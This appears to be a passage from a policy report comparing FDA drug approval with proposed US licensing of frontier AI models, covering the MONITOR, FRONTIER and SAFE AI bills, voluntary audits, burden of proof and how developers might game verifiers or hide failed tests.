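Carpenter and Ezell call the FDA's system "approval regulation." A company must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Approval regulation therefore requires both testing and a veto. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers to report certain test results, but did not make release depend on them. In 2026 the government used a veto without required tests, when the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

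Combining the two leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than a company would need to convince itself. A company with several drugs in development also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will soon submit another application. This incentive could be stronger in AI. Anthropic released four models between June and November 2026, so if it had misled a regulator in June, it would have faced the same regulator again by September.

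### Where AI fits badly

An AI model is harder to define for approval than a drug, because every pill of a drug contains the same molecule. A company can train a model further or connect it to software that lets it do new things, and either change can make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval. It would also struggle to combine evidence from different versions of a model, whereas thousands of patients taking one drug all provide information about the same product. Companies that build products on a model also make some of the decisions that affect its safety, often without the developer's expertise or knowledge of the model.

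Carpenter and Ezell are more worried about harms that nobody can measure or has thought of. Drug regulators know many of the likely problems, such as liver damage, and have established ways to detect them and estimate how often they occur. For AI, experts may be able to name a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be other harms that nobody has imagined. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis had this weakness because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Hong's laboratory trial suggests that the problem is less severe for some biological risks, since the researchers could at least define the tasks and count the participants who completed them. For loss of control, the problem is still about as severe as Carpenter and Ezell feared.

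Harm from an AI model may also spread beyond the people who use it. A bad heart drug mainly harms the patients who take it, but a pathogen made with a model's help could infect people in countries that had refused to approve the model. A country's refusal to approve a model therefore protects its citizens less than a refusal to approve a drug does.

Finally, an AI model can do harm before release if it is stolen, or during a test. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that developers might need approval for a large training run, or even to operate a large data centre. That would be like requiring permission to make a new molecule before anyone knew what it did.

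### Conditions that could make it work

Some features of the AI industry would help a regulator. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice an unreported project. The cost of training also keeps the number of leading developers small enough for a regulator to watch them all. However, more efficient training methods could let many smaller companies build dangerous models.

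Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval regulation for AI. The American drug law of 1906 allowed the government to remove bad products from sale but not to block new drugs in advance, and the science of trials and the law took decades to develop together. With simpler rules for AI, such as requirements to register models and report incidents, regulators could learn what to measure before they have to approve anything.

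That is sensible if there is enough time. But disasters prompted the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, and Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that society might not recover easily from the worst AI disasters. A regulator that waits for reliable tests could act too late, while one that starts early will have to approve or refuse models on weak evidence.

### Rules that produce information

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, brought together experts on the FDA and on AI policy to discuss the same comparison. In its memo, the institute argues that the FDA's rules are valuable for the information they produce as well as for the products they keep off the market. Companies have to study how their drugs work and document the results, and over decades this has created a field of expertise. AI developers have fewer such obligations and often prefer to keep this information private.

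A failed drug can still produce useful knowledge. After torcetrapib failed, other researchers could use the results and blood samples from Pfizer's trial. If an AI developer retrains a model after a bad test, outsiders may have nothing to study. Even when a regulator has the information, it does not necessarily publish it. The FDA, for example, kept its refusal letters confidential for years. An AI law would have to specify what the regulator publishes.

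The memo also argues that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, because that is when the company most needs the regulator's cooperation. If a model would earn $500 million a month, a $50 million fine would cost the developer three days' revenue, while blocking the release for three months would cost it $1.5 billion.

The institute wants developers to show that their products are useful as well as safe. This matters less for some uses of AI than for drugs. A programmer can quickly see whether a model's code runs, but a doctor cannot see whether a pill has prevented a heart attack. Students, however, cannot easily tell whether an AI tutor helps them, and in the trial by Liu and colleagues the tutor lowered students' grades. Requiring proof of benefit makes more sense for products like AI tutors than for a general model with thousands of uses.

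### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares MONITOR with two proposals from the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR | FRONTIER, revised version | SAFE AI |
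|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | New Senate bill | New version of a July House bill | Discussion draft |
| Main requirement | Government approval before release | Independent evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Compliance with safety standards set by the government |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
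| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three proposals is law. Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills not passed by then lapse, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

Of the three, MONITOR is closest to drug law. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing system for advanced models, which would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A developer would have to wait for a decision, as under the 1962 drug law. Under FRONTIER and SAFE AI, the government could block a model, but Hashim and colleagues do not describe a general requirement for permission. The difference matters most when the regulator is overworked or unsure, because under MONITOR a model would stay off the market until the regulator made a decision.

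Hashim and colleagues do not specify which models count as advanced, what evidence the regulator would need, on what grounds it could refuse approval, who would have to prove what, or how a developer could appeal. These details would determine how strict MONITOR is in practice.

The same trial result could lead to approval or refusal, depending on who has the burden of proof. Hong's trial, for example, found no significant uplift but could not rule out that the models doubled novices' chances of success. If the regulator had to prove that the models helped novices, this result would not be enough, and the developer could release them. The regulator could refuse approval if the developer had to rule out a doubling instead. Drug law puts the burden on the company, which is one reason the FDA can turn down a drug without proving that it is useless.

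A developer appealing against a refusal under MONITOR could not sell the model during the appeal. But if the government tried to withdraw a model already on sale, the developer could keep selling it during the appeal unless the order took effect immediately, so it would benefit from a slow appeal, as Upjohn did with Panalba.

### What SAFE AI and FRONTIER would add

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three proposals. Under it, government staff would test models before a company used them internally and before release. A rule that applied only at release would miss models like Anthropic's Model 2.

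The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into building them. CAISI could require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No drug law does anything similar, since the FDA can reject a drug but does not limit how quickly a company improves its chemistry.

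The act outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) would also include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability applies even to harms that regulators have not anticipated, but it compensates people only after they are harmed, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

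The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If Anthropic kept releasing models at the pace it set from June to November, it would release about ten more in those 18 months.

FRONTIER has changed since July. The first version, H.R. 9925, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her, has not signed on to it.

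The July bill would mainly have required developers to disclose more. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, they would have had to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and the government would have kept a public register of large developers. Three of the four definitions of a critical incident did not require actual harm, so the government could have learned from near misses. AI has no equivalent of ClinicalTrials.gov, and the register would have filled part of that gap, although a list of companies reveals less than a list of models and tests.

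The FRONTIER Act covered companies based on how much they spend on AI research (Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan introduce bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had applied some of its rules to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*). Research spending is the better measure, because a company can build a dangerous model before it has sold anything. But neither measure depends on what the model can do, and a small company could make a dangerous model by modifying someone else's.

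### Auditors without a veto

While Congress debates these bills, the White House is relying on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). The task force that set this deadline, the Super Intelligence Force, is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

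Companies have committed to hire auditors but not to follow their advice. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor could stop a release only if the company had agreed to give it that power and kept its word. This makes the auditors weaker than a drug trial's data monitoring committee, which is backed by the FDA's power to halt the trial. If a company ignores an AI auditor's warning, no regulator with licensing power can step in, although the government might find another law to use, as it did against Anthropic.

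The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. An auditor hired in December will have to start without the standards or wait for them.

The audits could still uncover mistakes, as METR did in Anthropic's staff survey, and give regulators practice before a law takes effect. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies want audits to be mandatory. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) argued that voluntary commitments cover only what companies allow.

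### Objections to licensing

Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a six-month review had begun on the day Anthropic released each of its four models, none would have been available by early December. A regulator could reduce the delay by working with the developer during training, as the FDA does during drug development, and by giving minor updates a shorter review. But it could not eliminate the delay without giving up some of the best evidence. For example, a ten-day review could not include an eight-week trial like Hong's.

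Regulators could also save time by approving a model first and requiring further tests afterwards. Drug regulators often do this, but Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research. An AI developer would have even less reason to finish a study of a model that it had already replaced.

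Critics can also object that a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to judge it safe. The AI Now Institute partly agrees, and thinks FDA-style rules fit particular applications better than the underlying model. A regulator could test a medical chatbot more easily than everything its underlying model might do. But someone planning a biological attack would not need an approved application, so approving only applications would miss that danger. The better answer is to make the model's licence depend on a short list of catastrophic harms and leave ordinary uses to other laws, though the regulator would still miss harms that aren't on the list.

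Some people fear that regulators would serve the industry. The FDA gets part of its budget from company fees, and the AI Now Institute thinks this gives companies leverage over the agency. The Great American AI Act would have let CAISI charge fees to large developers and to the organisations that verify their models. SAFE AI proposes placing government staff inside companies. This would give the staff much better access, but could lead to closeness like that between Biogen and FDA officials over aducanumab.

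Independent verifiers have a different weakness if developers choose and pay them. Suppose five verifiers would each wrongly pass a dangerous model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer that could consult all five and submit only the best report would have a 41% chance of getting the model through (1 − 0.9^5). The regulator could prevent this by assigning the verifier or requiring the developer to submit every report. The July version of FRONTIER would have ordered the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to check each year whether verifiers were still independent. These checks would help expose the problem, but only after some verifiers had become too lenient.

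Companies can also influence the law before there is a regulator to capture. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that its spokesperson said would require testing, transparency, independent evaluation and strong security (New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026)). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Both descriptions could be true, because a law can require extensive testing while giving the government little power to act on the results.

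Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. Strict American rules could slow American developers or encourage them to move abroad, a concern in the debate over federal law that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The history of drug regulation offers some reassurance, because Europe once had looser standards than the United States, and Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe moved towards the stricter system rather than the reverse. An approval rule can also apply to everyone who wants to sell in a country, so a developer would gain less by moving.

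But the comparison with drugs is only partly reassuring. A drug company that leaves the American market loses its American patients, while a foreign AI developer could still reach Americans by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. It could also build a dangerous model without selling it in the United States. Licensing would need international agreements to deal with either case. Without them, licensing could still reduce the risk from American developers, though the benefit would be smaller if foreign developers soon caught up.

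Governments also risk regulating too early. The California State Assembly quotes the International AI Safety Report's warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. Politicians have mostly preferred to wait. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while milder ones that resembled the companies' existing practices had become law. Emergency powers are useful only if someone detects a danger in time, but they are easier to defend under this uncertainty than a full licensing system, because the government would use them only against models that looked unusually dangerous.

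### What would make a refusal credible

A licensing system changes what developers do only if they believe the regulator might refuse a license. Suppose a model is worth $2 billion to its developer, and $300 million of safety work would raise its chance of approval from 50% to 90%. The work is worth 0.4 × $2 billion = $800 million to the company, so the company pays for it. If the regulator approves nearly everything, the same work adds almost nothing to the chance of release, and the company has a much weaker reason to do it.

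The regulator would need access to the model and its test history. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways the regulator could be misled. It might see only some of the tests, examine the original model but not a modified one, or never learn that a developer exists. It could also see every test and still miss a danger that none of them measured. Access should therefore include models that companies use internally, versions without the usual safeguards, and records of failed tests.

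The failed tests matter because AI developers can retrain and retest a model quickly. If a developer makes ten superficial changes to a dangerous model and repeats the test after each, it gets ten chances of a lucky pass, like a sponsor that measures a useless drug on ten outcomes. A regulator that saw only the passing result would think the model had passed a strict test. Requiring developers to register each test before they run it would prevent them from hiding the failed ones.

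Access to AI models is of little use to a regulator without staff who can interpret what they find. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and banks are easier to understand than frontier models. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and allowed it to pay experts above the normal government scale. That annual budget is within the range Prasad and Makary give for the cost of a single pivotal drug trial. It would pay for about 12 of the larger uplift trials estimated earlier, at $8 million each, leaving little for staff or other tests.

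The regulator could leave some tests to others, as the FDA does with most drug trials, but it would need to repeat the most important tests and investigate surprising results. Otherwise it would have to trust the developer or the verifier whenever either disagreed with its own staff.

A government agency that approves AI models would need to set its standard before seeing the results. For biological uplift, it could set a margin and name the version of the model that the trial must use. The developer would then know in advance that a model that missed the margin could not be released without stronger safeguards and a new test. Without a standard set in advance, a refusal would look arbitrary to the developer, and others would find it hard to trust an approval.

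For many dangers, nobody can yet write such a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because it relies on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. A regulator could start with risks that researchers know how to test and add others later. But it would have to make decisions about loss of control before it had a reliable test, and the law would have to say whether a developer may release a model when neither the developer nor the regulator can show how dangerous it is.
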